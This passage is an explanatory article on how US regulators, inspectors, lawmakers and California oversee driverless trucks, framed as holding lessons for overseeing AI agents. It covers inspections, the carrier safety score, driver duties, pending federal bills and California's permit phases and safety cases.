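# Safety oversight of driverless trucks and its lessons for AI agents

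## How truck safety is overseen, and where the rules assume a driver

Driverless trucks are heavy goods vehicles that computers drive on public roads with nobody aboard to take over. US truck safety law, which Congress began with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935 and expanded in 1984 and 1986, was built around a person in the cab. It relies on a licensed driver, a registered company that answers for the truck, and officers who stop and examine trucks on the road. Taking out the driver removes the licence and also disrupts the inspection, because a roadside officer needs the driver to provide documents, answer questions and press the brake pedal. Regulators, truck makers, unions and inspectors disagree about what should take the driver's place. A similar question faces anyone who approves or monitors AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as sending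 messages, making purchases or operating equipment.

Two agencies of the US Department of Transportation oversee truck safety together with the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for new vehicles and makes manufacturers report and remedy safety defects. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates the companies that run trucks across state lines, their drivers and the way they operate. States issue the licences, write the traffic laws and employ most of the officers who carry out inspections. A state that takes money from the main federal grant programme must bring its own rules into line with new federal ones within three years, according to FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), a notice in which the agency asked the public which of its rules driverless operation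 would disrupt. In its budget request for 2026, FMCSA (2025) reported millions of inspections and thousands of audits each year.

An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, fits this division badly because it is equipment, which NHTSA regulates, but does the job of a driver, whom FMCSA regulates. FMCSA's preliminary position in 2019 was to leave any standards for the equipment to NHTSA and write rules only for the carriers that use it.

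### Before the truck moves

Manufacturers certify their own trucks, and no federal official approves a design before sale. The manufacturer declares on a label fixed to the vehicle that it meets the federal safety standards in force, and NHTSA checks afterwards by testing vehicles, investigating defects and ordering recalls. Some of those standards assume that a person is looking through the windscreen. The Department of Transportation plans to change the ones on wipers, mirrors and steering, according to Overdrive's *DOT clearing way for driverless trucks with wiper, mirror, steering exemptions*. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need, as Garner-Bunch reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (2026).

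No federal standard covers how well the software drives. FMCSA acknowledged the gap in 2019, and NHTSA has so far only planned to ask the public how it should assess such systems. That plan appears in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of forthcoming rules.

Drivers face many more checks. A state agency issues the commercial licence, and federal law requires at least a written test and a road test in the type of vehicle the applicant will drive. The licence is required for trucks of 26,001 pounds or more, and for smaller ones carrying hazardous loads that need warning placards. FMCSA's general safety rules start at 10,001 pounds. A medical examiner must find the driver physically fit, under standards first issued in the late 1930s. The employer must test for drugs before hiring, at random, after serious crashes, on reasonable suspicion, and before a driver who has failed a test returns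 to work.

Hours-of-service rules are meant to limit fatigue. A truck driver may drive for 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off. Drivers are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight, and 34 consecutive hours off duty restart the weekly count. An electronic device connected to the engine keeps the log. FMCSA is studying ways to loosen some of these limits. The Department of Transportation (2026) describes one pilot programme that lets drivers split the 10-hour rest, and another that lets them pause the 14-hour clock for between 30 minutes and three hours. When software drives, it is not obvious what these rules would apply to. FMCSA made the same point about drug and alcohol tests in 2019, and commenters made it to the agency about hours of service.

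The last party is the motor carrier, the company that moves the goods and answers to FMCSA for doing so safely. It registers with the agency and receives a number that links later inspections and crashes to it. It must report how many trucks it has, how far they travel and what they carry, and update this information every two years. FMCSA has paused enforcement of updates due on or after 1 June 2026 while it stabilises a new registration system called Motus, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). The carrier must also keep a qualification file on each driver, run a drug-testing programme, maintain its trucks systematically and have each one inspected at least once a year. If a driver reports defects, the carrier must deal with them before sending the truck out again.

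For ordinary freight, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicle, and the carrier registers first and undergoes a safety audit later. Only the driver has to pass a government test before going on the road. A driverless truck has no driver to test, and no federal test of its software replaces that step.

### Inspection and the out-of-service order

An officer may stop a truck and inspect it at a weigh station or on the shoulder. Officers across North America follow procedures from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of enforcement officials and industry representatives. A full inspection (Level I) has 37 steps. The officer interviews the driver, checks the licence, medical certificate, duty log and shipping papers, and looks for signs of alcohol, drugs or illness. The officer then goes around and underneath the truck to examine brakes, tyres, steering, lights, the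 tractor-trailer coupling, and how the load is fastened. A walk-around inspection (Level II) covers the driver and whatever the officer can see without going underneath, and Level III covers the driver's credentials and hours.

A vehicle-only inspection (Level V) includes the mechanical checks of a full inspection but leaves out the checks on the driver. Officers often do it at a carrier's premises. Of the existing levels, it best suits a driverless truck, though somebody still has to sit in the cab and work the controls.

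An officer who finds a serious enough fault issues an out-of-service order, which keeps the driver or vehicle off the road until the fault is corrected. CVSA defines what is serious enough and revises the criteria every year. Seventeen changes took effect on 1 April 2026, according to FreightWaves' *CVSA Approves 17 Changes to 2026 Out-of-Service Criteria*. A truck goes out of service if a fifth of its brakes are defective (two on a common ten-brake tractor-trailer). It also goes out of service if a wheel rim has lost a piece more than three inches long at the bead, where the tyre seats. A driver goes out of service for having beer of 0.5 per cent alcohol or more while on duty or, since April, if tampering with the electronic log makes it impossible to tell what happened. The criteria also cover hazardous loads and carriers that FMCSA has ordered to stop operating.

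An officer with a torch and a brake gauge can judge very little about software. FMCSA did not want officers running diagnostic tests on an ADS, and in 2019 it suggested an indicator that would show whether the system was fully working, like the warning lamp for anti-lock brakes. CVSA instead has an enhanced inspection that certified carrier staff perform before and during a trip, in place of routine roadside checks.

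### The carrier's safety score

An officer enters the violations in a federal database, and states add their reports of crashes that killed or injured someone or left a vehicle in need of a tow. FMCSA turns these records into a score for each carrier and uses it to decide whom to warn, inspect or investigate. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) defines the score's seven categories. The last column below gives the percentile at which an ordinary freight carrier becomes a priority. The thresholds for passenger and hazardous-materials carriers are mostly stricter.

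| Category | What counts against the carrier | What it judges | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Driving | Speeding, reckless driving, texting, no seat belt | Driver | 65 |
| Crash Indicator | Number and severity of crashes, leaving out those FMCSA found not preventable | Outcome | 65 |
| Hours-of-Service Compliance | Driving too long, driving while ill or fatigued, missing logs | Driver | 65 |
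| Vehicle Maintenance | Bad brakes or lights, badly secured loads | Vehicle and load | 80 |
| Controlled Substances/Alcohol | Use or possession, no testing programme | Driver | 80 |
| Hazardous Materials Compliance | Leaks, missing labels or placards | Load | 80 |
| Driver Fitness | No valid licence, no medical qualification | Driver | 80 |

Four of the seven judge the driver. How badly a driverless fleet would fit them depends on the arithmetic. Each violation carries a severity from 1 to 10, and recent ones weigh more than old ones, up to a limit of 24 months. For Unsafe Driving, the carrier's measure is

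*sum of (severity × time weight) ÷ (average number of trucks × utilization factor)*

where the utilization factor gives credit for trucks that cover many miles. A carrier with 20 trucks, average mileage and a single recent violation of severity 10, which counts threefold in its first six months, has a measure of 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. FMCSA then ranks that figure against carriers with a similar number of inspections showing such violations, on a scale where 100 is worst.

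For hours, drugs and fitness, the method divides a carrier's violation total by its number of driver inspections. A fleet without drivers would have no driver inspections, so those three categories would measure nothing. The Unsafe Driving category could also miss violations by driverless trucks, though it looks more adaptable because a computer can speed or change lanes badly. It counts only violations that officers record in inspections that include the driver. If an officer stopped a driverless truck for speeding and then did a vehicle-only inspection, the violation would not add to the carrier's total.

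The credit for distance is also a problem because it applies only up to 200,000 miles per truck a year, almost exactly what one person could drive at 60 miles an hour for the full 11 hours a day on 300 days. At the same speed and over as many days, a driverless truck running 20 hours a day would pass 350,000 miles, and its carrier would fall outside the range in which FMCSA adjusts for exposure.

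The loss would matter because the score predicts crashes. FMCSA's 2014 test found that carriers with at least one category over the threshold later had a crash rate 79 per cent higher than active carriers with none. The categories most strongly linked to crash risk were Crash Indicator and two that are about the driver, Unsafe Driving and Hours-of-Service Compliance. These findings come from fleets of human drivers, so they don't show whether, for example, maintenance violations would predict crashes among driverless trucks. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Congress removed freight carriers' results from public view in 2015.

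FMCSA has approved a replacement, described in its *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology*. It also has seven categories, but it moves drug and alcohol violations into Unsafe Driving and splits maintenance in two. One of the two maintenance categories, "Vehicle Maintenance: Driver Observed", is new and covers defects that a driver could reasonably notice or a walk-around inspection could detect. Three categories would then judge the driver's conduct or qualifications, and a fourth would be based on what a driver could notice. The mileage limit would rise to 250,000. The June 2026 methodology still uses the old scheme, and FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* described the overhaul as still pending.

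### Levels of automation and the safe stop

Regulators sort automated vehicles by a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the person watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system drives within stated conditions and handles its own failures without needing a person to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same everywhere.

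The legal distinction is between Levels 3 and 4. FMCSA's *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), a second request for comment, states that a licensed person must sit behind the wheel at every level up to 3, so the driver rules apply unchanged at those levels. A driverless truck is one driven by a Level 4 system with no human driver aboard.

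The stated conditions, which engineers call the truck's operational design domain, are the types of road, area, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer built the system. A system might handle only interstate highways between two cities in dry weather. A human driver would then bring the truck to the highway and take over at the other end, with a licence and an hours-of-service log like any other driver. FMCSA expects the carrier to know these limits and stay within them, but in 2019 it was still asking how to ensure that.

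When the system cannot continue driving because a sensor has failed or the truck has met something outside its operating conditions, it should bring the truck to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling well off the road is best, but a badly damaged truck may only be able to stop in a traffic lane, so a minimal risk condition can still leave considerable risk.

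A person elsewhere may then help. FMCSA distinguishes a remote driver from a remote assistant. A remote driver can operate the truck from a distance and must meet the ordinary driver rules. A remote assistant advises or authorises the truck but does not steer, brake or accelerate it, and may also talk to the police. Neither can inspect the truck in person.

### The duties that need somebody aboard

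In 2017, FMCSA believed that its regulations required a trained driver behind the wheel at all times. By 2019 it had reread them, found no such requirement, and announced that it would interpret "driver" to include a Level 4 or 5 automated system within its operating conditions. The remaining obstacles to driverless trucks are specific tasks that the regulations assign to the driver. FMCSA is preparing a proposed rule to address these tasks. The proposal was due in August 2026 but had not appeared when Heavy Duty Trucking reported on the Department of Transportation's automated-vehicle strategy in September.

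The best-known rule that assumes a driver is the one on warning triangles. When a truck stops on the road or the shoulder for anything but ordinary traffic, the driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, the farthest of them 100 feet away on an ordinary two-way road and 200 feet on a divided highway. The rule also covers a driverless truck stopped in a minimal risk condition beside an interstate, which has nobody to set out the devices. In October 2026 FMCSA gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption to use flashing beacons instead, as Garner-Bunch reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

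Loads shift and straps work loose, so the driver must check the cargo within the first 50 miles, and again at each change of duty status or after three hours or 150 miles, whichever comes first. FMCSA suggested in 2019 that better technology might replace the check for tension. A sensor can detect a slack strap, but a person has to tighten it. The rule exempts sealed trailers that the driver has orders not to open, so the problem is smaller for them and larger for flatbeds carrying steel or timber.

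Documents are easier to deal with, because a driverless truck has no licence, medical certificate or duty log to show, and the remaining papers can be sent as data. FMCSA has also been cutting such paperwork for human drivers. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that the agency dropped a federal requirement for drivers to report their own violations to their home state and the requirement to carry the electronic log's manual.

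The mechanical part of a full inspection relies on someone in the cab. An officer lying beside the trailer asks that person to apply the brakes, then measures how far each pushrod travels. The person also switches on the lamps, turns the steering wheel so that the officer can gauge its free play, and rocks the tractor gently against the locked trailer to test the coupling. Software could do all of this on command if its developer built an inspection mode, but the officer would need a way to give the commands and very good grounds for believing that the truck will not move while someone is underneath it.

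Drivers also smell hot brakes, feel tyres going soft and hear things dragging, and they draw on this when they report defects to the carrier. Truck makers can fit sensors for many of these faults, but each sensor detects only the kind of fault it was designed to find.

The table lists the main duties. The rule numbers refer to Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Duty of the driver | Rule | Could a machine perform it? |
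|---|---|---|
| Set out warning triangles after a stop | 392.22 | No, but a beacon on the cab can give a different warning |
| Check the load during the trip | 392.9 | Partly: sensors can detect movement or slack, and a person must fix it |
| Make sure before driving that brakes, tyres and lights work | 392.7, 396.13 | Partly: self-tests cover electronics and air pressure, and ground staff must look for cracks, leaks and wear |
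| Report defects after the day's work | 396.11 | Mostly, for faults that sensors can detect |
| Show licence, medical certificate and duty log | 383, 391, 395 | Nothing to show; proof of the software's version and operating conditions could replace them |
| Hand over shipping papers for hazardous goods | 177.817 | Yes, as data, if the rule allows it and emergency crews can read it at a crash |
| Work brakes, lights and steering for an inspector | 396.9 and CVSA procedure | Yes, with an inspection mode that the officer can trust |
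| Pass an inspection report to the carrier | 396.9 | Yes, electronically |
| Obey traffic law, including an officer's signal to stop | 392.2 | Yes, if the system recognises the signal |
| Stop at railway crossings with certain hazardous loads | 392.10 | Yes |
| Stay with a vehicle carrying hazardous goods when it stops on a public road | 397.5 | No: the rule calls for a person, and a camera can only watch |
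| Stop after a crash and help the injured | State law | Partly: the truck can stop and call for help, and cannot give first aid |
| Rest after 11 hours of driving | 395.3 | No need, though the vehicle still requires checks on a schedule |

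## The case for changing only the rules that presume a driver

The companies that develop driverless trucks, their trade association and the current Department of Transportation favour a small set of changes. They would exempt driverless trucks from the rules that guard against human weaknesses in drivers, rewrite the few that require a person to do something by hand, and keep the rest in force. Motor carriers would answer to FMCSA as they do today.

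Developers argue from the purpose of each rule. FMCSA limits drivers to 11 hours at the wheel and requires drug tests because tired or intoxicated people crash. Software is never tired or drunk, so applying these rules to it would prevent no crashes. Other rules still serve a purpose without a driver. Approaching traffic needs a warning when a truck stops on the shoulder, which is why developers asked to use beacons instead of triangles. Most of the rules, however, concern the truck and the company. Brakes wear out and loads shift whoever is driving, so developers see no reason to change the duties to maintain the brakes and secure the load.

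NHTSA has applied the same reasoning to vehicle design, where a brake pedal adds no safety if nobody is there to press it. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that only software can drive, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

On this view, existing rules already settle who is responsible. If a driverless truck leaves the yard with worn brakes, its carrier has broken the same rule as any other carrier would. FMCSA wrote in 2019 that its authority over trucks and carriers does not depend on a person driving, and that it can still take action if an automated truck runs unsafely. NHTSA keeps its power over the equipment, and automation may have an advantage here, because a recall of driving software reaches every truck that runs it, while taking one dangerous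 driver off the road doesn't stop other drivers with the same habit.

Supporters also argue that a separate code would be impractical. On a single trip, a person may drive a Level 4 truck on city streets and software may drive it on the interstate. Under two sets of rules, the carrier would have to switch from one to the other each time the truck entered or left the interstate. FMCSA's preliminary plan in 2019 was therefore to adapt the existing rules.

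### How FMCSA reread its own rules

FMCSA first took the opposite view. In 2017 it held that a trained driver had to be at the wheel unless the agency had granted a waiver or exemption. In March 2018 it asked the public whether software might do the driver's job under the existing rules.

FMCSA received 98 responses, 68 of them from individuals. Four developers responded, namely Embark, Uber, Tesla and Waymo. Technology companies wanted FMCSA to confirm that its rules did not require a human driver at all times, or else to reconsider its definition of "driver". They said that trucks driving themselves only between highway exits would suit shippers with warehouses close to the highway. Many other commenters opposed driverless vehicles altogether but did not address what the existing rules required.

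In October 2018, the Department of Transportation first announced that it would read "driver" to include automated systems. It did not change the text of the rules, so a later administration could presumably return to the 2017 reading with another announcement. This helps explain why developers want Congress to write the newer reading into law.

The 2019 notice also went through the rules one by one. FMCSA thought drug and alcohol testing did not apply to software. It wanted to change very little for people who might take control of the truck, and the bans on texting and hand-held phones would still apply to them. FMCSA considered a special licence endorsement for automated trucks, but thought it too early to propose one because the systems differed so much.

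Under its more inventive approach to working hours, only time at the controls would count as driving. Work done while the software drove would count as on duty but not driving, and a person resting in the sleeper berth could log that time as rest, as one member of a two-driver team does now. One person could then accompany a truck that ran day and night, sleeping while the software drove.

For the truck itself, FMCSA considered adding rules. It listed these possibilities:

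- inspections of the truck before and after each trip
- a regular inspection of the ADS, at least once a year or at some other interval
- minimum qualifications for the people who maintain the ADS, like those that brake inspectors already need
- a system at each carrier to make sure that every truck runs the current version of safety-critical software
- an ability in the truck to detect emergency vehicles, get out of their way and handle work zones

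FMCSA also expected the manufacturer or developer to certify to the carrier what the system could do and under which operating conditions. The certification would rest on the company's voluntary safety assessment. Where the agency needed technical standards, it preferred to adopt ones that industry bodies had agreed on. It asked whether to restrict or prohibit fully automated operation for some vehicles, such as buses, trucks pulling several trailers and vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

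Even FMCSA, the agency that went furthest in interpreting the rules as not requiring a human driver, never planned only to delete requirements. It became more cautious in 2023, after 181 further comments. It then asked whether carriers should have to notify it before running trucks with nobody at the wheel, and whether they should first submit evidence that they could manage those trucks safely. It also asked how many such trucks there were, which it had no sure way of knowing without a notification rule.

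The 2023 questions on inspection went further than those of 2019. A truck that stops only for fuel and maintenance travels much farther between human checks, so FMCSA asked whether it should have extra inspections. It also asked what such trucks should transmit about their brakes, tyres, steering and software if states let them bypass weigh stations, and how police would prevent smugglers and cargo thieves from using a truck that nobody stops. In the meantime, existing inspection rules, including those for roadside inspections, would continue to apply. The notice also asked about the supervision of remote assistants.

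FMCSA sent a draft of the proposed rule to the White House for review in December 2023, according to the Transportation Lawyers Association, but did not publish it. FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks* described little progress under the Biden administration. The agency missed its next target, August 2026, and apparently still had not published the proposal in early December.

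The Unified Agenda entry gives some idea of the planned rule's scope. Lockridge (2026) reported in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that FMCSA could amend its rules on licences and driver qualifications, drug and alcohol testing, driving, vehicle parts, and inspection, repair and maintenance. That is nearly everything discussed in 2019 except working hours, though the hours rules could still change through a new definition of "driver". After eight years of consultation, nobody outside the government knows which of the additions FMCSA has kept.

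### What the statute requires

FMCSA believes that it needs no new law to write this rule. The Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984 orders the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the task to FMCSA, to set minimum safety standards for commercial vehicles. At a minimum, the regulations must ensure five things:

1. that vehicles are "maintained, equipped, loaded, and operated safely"
2. that the responsibilities of operators do not impair their ability to drive safely
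3. that operators are physically fit enough to drive safely
4. that the work does not damage their physical condition
5. that nobody coerces an operator into breaking the safety rules

In 2023 FMCSA relied on the first clause, together with an older power, from 1935, over the safety of a carrier's operations and equipment. It called the other four clauses "not immediately relevant". This is a natural reading, because the first clause concerns vehicles and doesn't specify who or what operates them. The other four concern the health and freedom of a person, so they protect nobody when no person is driving.

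The law's clauses about drivers still matter for anyone who drives the truck at either end of the trip or controls it remotely, and FMCSA plans to keep the existing driver rules for those people. The first clause gives FMCSA authority over driverless trucks, but it also imposes a duty, because the regulations "shall ensure" safe operation. If FMCSA lifted the driver rules for these trucks and put nothing in their place, someone challenging the final rule could ask which regulation ensures that the software drives safely. The agency would probably reply that the carrier's general duties do so, along with NHTSA's power over defects. The law also requires FMCSA to consider a rule's costs and benefits before issuing it, so the agency would need some estimate of how safe these trucks are.

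### The national strategy of September 2026

The current U.S. Department of Transportation argues in *America Leads* (2026), its national strategy for automated vehicles for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, that rules that assume a human driver can, if left unchanged, create barriers that serve no safety purpose when a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The strategy, released on 3 September 2026, also presents safety oversight as a condition for the industry's growth. It is not binding, and *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as a road map of rules and guidance to come.

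The strategy keeps the existing division of labour between NHTSA, FMCSA and the states, and the department expects their roles to support one another more as automated vehicles spread. If a driverless truck breaks a traffic law, for example, NHTSA may treat the violation as evidence of a safety defect. An ordinary traffic stop could then lead to a recall, which is an important part of the case for keeping the existing system. But this depends on the officer's report reaching NHTSA and on somebody there recognising a pattern.

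Several planned measures deal with practical problems caused by the driver's absence. FMCSA is working out how police, firefighters and tow crews should deal with a truck that has an empty cab. Lockridge lists some likely questions, such as how to tell whether the system is on, how to reach the remote staff, and how to switch the system off and move the truck. In December 2025, the agency in charge of hazardous materials asked for comments on how emergency crews would learn what a crashed driverless truck was carrying. NHTSA is preparing to ask for comments on the first federal performance standards for automated driving. The department has also ruled out making deployment wait for special road infrastructure, so the trucks must be able to operate on existing roads.

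The strategy gave developers less than they wanted on state law. The department promised to encourage states to adopt more consistent rules, but it did not propose to override their authority over the rules of the road. In 2019, FMCSA had likewise only discouraged states from adopting stricter rules for automated trucks, saying these could interfere with interstate commerce. Neither position prevents a state from requiring a person in the cab.

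### Congress and the override of state law

Developers want a single national rule because long-haul freight crosses state lines. Thirty-five states allow some testing or use of automated trucks and others restrict it, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). If one state on a route requires a human driver, the carrier must put one aboard at the border or send the truck another way.

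Fong, a California Republican, introduced the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025. Its central provision, a single sentence, would allow Level 4 and Level 5 trucks to operate in interstate commerce with no driver aboard and no remote driver. By 30 September 2027, the Secretary of Transportation would have to clarify that the rules on working hours, drug testing, electronic logs, licences and physical fitness do not apply to the software. The Secretary could not issue regulations that "unduly burden" carriers using automated trucks or discriminate against those trucks. The bill would also permit beacons and exclude sensors from the limit on a truck's width.

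Valid federal law pre-empts, or displaces, conflicting state law. The bill's heading describes it as clarifying the pre-emption of state laws that require a human occupant, but the provision itself only grants a permission and doesn't mention the states. A court would probably find that a state cannot forbid what Congress has expressly allowed between states, but an explicit sentence on pre-emption would have left less room for dispute.

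In May 2026 the House transport committee added a section on automated trucks to the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion highway bill. Fong's office describes the section as the framework from his bill, and Aurora and Kodiak, two leading truck developers, welcomed it. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026), which represents developers and some of their customers, wrote to the committee in support. It praised the provision on beacons, saying they would also keep human drivers from having to walk beside live traffic. It also backed a national performance standard, saying companies need certainty to invest.

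According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the committee's version is considerably less permissive than the one Fong introduced. The table compares the two.

| | AMERICA DRIVES Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | None specified | Manufacturer certifies a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
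| The driver's duties | Switched off where they apply only to humans | Manufacturer normally takes on those that concern real-time driving |
| Remote staff | Definitions only | Must hold a commercial licence and work in the United States |
| Person aboard | Never required | Required for hazardous materials and for vehicles that mainly carry minors |
| Crash reports | Not covered | Current federal reporting duty largely becomes permanent |
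| State law | Federal permission to run without a driver between states | Department may set aside a stricter state rule, case by case |

Congress would thus move part of the responsibility from the carrier to the manufacturer, which departs from the claim that the carrier answers for everything. Sidley also points to an oddity in the ban on driverless hazardous loads. If a manufacturer has shown that its truck is at least as safe as a human driver, requiring a person aboard might make those trips less safe than they could be. The committee may have doubted that a safety case would be reliable enough for a tanker or a school bus.

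Supporters and lawyers disagree about how much state law the committee's bill would displace. Fong's office describes a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* likewise reported that national standards would replace varying state rules. Sidley found a much narrower effect. The bill would adjust the department's existing power to set aside a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. Companies could not enforce this in court themselves and would have to persuade FMCSA to open a proceeding against the state.

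Sidley's reading seems safer because it follows the legal mechanism step by step. FMCSA has seldom used the power. Its best-known attempt came in 2018, against California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of the law under Chevron deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine, so FMCSA would have to convince judges that its reading was the best one. The power also depends on comparing a state rule with a federal one, and until there is a federal regulation on driverless trucks, there seems to be no federal rule that a state's requirement for a human driver could be stricter than.

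Neither bill is law. The committee approved the highway bill by 62 votes to 2, but the Senate's committees had not yet released their own text (Holland & Knight, 2026). In June the senators in charge blamed the delay on the number of committees involved, according to Roll Call's *'Time's a-ticking' on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The House then postponed its floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). The existing highway law is due to expire on 30 September.

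By November, debate had turned to the next Congress. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the campaign group Transportation for America, Davis (2026) objected that the committee's likely Democratic leader wanted to use the bill as the starting point for a new one. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the present Congress ends in January, so the truck provisions would have to be reintroduced. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Sidley names as a possible route to broader national uniformity, was also still pending in the House after a subcommittee considered it earlier in the year.

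### Protections that leave with the driver

Critics object that this approach removes protections before anything replaces them. The commercial licence is the clearest example. Drivers must pass a road test to get one, and software can also drive badly, but no federal standard takes the test's place. In 2019 FMCSA only expected companies to follow voluntary guidance.

A human driver is also a check on the carrier. Because Congress told FMCSA to prevent coercion, a driver has some legal backing in refusing to take out a truck with bad brakes. A driverless truck has no one in the cab to coerce or to refuse the trip. Developers can program the truck not to start when a sensor finds a fault, but they also decide which faults will stop it.

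The objection is stronger because the AMERICA DRIVES Act would set a deadline for lifting the driver rules but none for adopting a performance standard. Its ban on regulations that discriminate against automated trucks might even hinder a replacement. If FMCSA required extra inspections because driverless trucks run almost without a break, as it considered doing in 2023, a carrier could complain that trucks with human drivers face no such rule.

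Supporters reply that the public loses less protection than it seems to. FMCSA has kept the inspection and maintenance rules in force until it issues new ones, and NHTSA can still investigate and recall trucks. Manufacturers certify all new trucks themselves, so driverless trucks get no special treatment. If the software drives more safely than people do, delaying it also leads to people being hurt. The industry association reports that its members have logged more than 360 million automated miles, but that total combines robotaxis with trucks, so it isn't enough to establish how safe the trucks are. Developers add that they are themselves asking for a national standard.

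The reply works well for the rules on fatigue, drugs and medical fitness, which a regulator could drop for software now with little risk. It is much weaker for driving skill. Recalls mostly begin after something has gone wrong on the road. Self-certification works for brakes and lamps because the manufacturer has a measurable standard to certify against. Without such a standard for driving, each manufacturer would decide for itself what its certificate meant.

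The BUILD America 250 Act would narrow the gap by requiring a safety case and, according to Transport Topics, giving the department two years to finalise the standards. But the manufacturer would still write the argument, gather the evidence and certify the result. Sidley notes that the bill leaves open how regulators would judge whether a safety case is good enough.

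## The case for proof and a permit before deployment

In the United States, drivers must pass a state's tests before they may drive a heavy truck alone. Supporters of permits want companies to meet a similar condition before their software drives one. They argue that recalls and fines come only after the software has made a mistake, and that people in surrounding cars bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. They therefore want a public authority to examine the evidence before a truck runs with an empty cab, let the company expand in stages, and have the power to order its trucks off the road.

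Versions of this position differ mainly in who judges the evidence. The highway bill in Congress would have manufacturers certify their own safety cases. In California, a state agency decides whether the safety case is good enough. Texas also requires permission, but grants it based on the company's own statements.

### California's three phases

Until 28 April 2026, California banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban that day and described the new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require a developer to go through three phases in a fixed order, with a separate permit for each.

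| Phase | In the cab | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-driver testing | A trained test driver, ready to take over at once | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case, and proof that it could pay $5 million in damages |
| Driverless testing | Nobody to drive | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, and a safety case that also covers operating conditions, remote staff and emergency crews |
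| Deployment | Nobody to drive | Another 500,000 miles without a driver, and the DMV's approval of the results |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires test miles to cover the whole area and all the conditions in which the developer intends the truck to drive. Up to 400,000 miles in each phase may come from other states if the developer reports on them as California requires. Covington puts the total at a million miles or more before deployment, including at least 200,000 in California. A company that already runs driverless trucks in Texas could therefore meet most of the requirement with miles driven there.

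Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive permits, while the Teamsters union sued the DMV over the rules (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). By late September, Kodiak and the carrier DTL Transport were hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

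The state sets strict requirements for test drivers. They must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time, and must have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The usual rules on working hours and drug tests still apply, and the developer must train drivers on its system, including the system's limitations.

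California also limits where the trucks can go and what they can carry. Driverless trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuel stations. The state excludes tankers carrying bulk liquids, oversize loads, household moves, and hazardous loads that need placards. The developer must certify that the software cannot drive outside its operating conditions.

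A developer with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes, which California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog or wet roads
- a new make or model of truck
- different days or hours of operation

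For heavy trucks, each such application requires another 250,000 miles of testing, at least 50,000 of them in California. A new version of the driving software does not require an application. The developer must tell the DMV which version each test truck carries and must promise to issue updates when safety requires them. But the permit rules would apparently let it rewrite much of the software after deployment without further testing, as long as the truck kept to the same roads, speeds and hours.

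### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the 1990s. In California the argument must show that the automated driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Developers submit a description of the safety case for all three phases, including the one with a safety driver.

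The description must cover five kinds of safety. Functional safety concerns parts that break, such as a camera that goes dark. Safety of the intended function concerns errors made by a system that is working as designed, such as braking hard for a plastic bag. AI safety concerns risks specific to machine learning, such as encountering objects unlike any in the training data. Cybersecurity concerns attacks, and operational safety concerns the people and procedures around the truck.

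The rules also name 14 topics, from system design to what happens after a crash, and some require specific facts. For remote assistance, for example, the developer must give the average and longest delay on the link between truck and assistant, and describe how it tested that operations can tolerate those delays. For safety management, it must give examples of incidents it detected and explain how it dealt with them.

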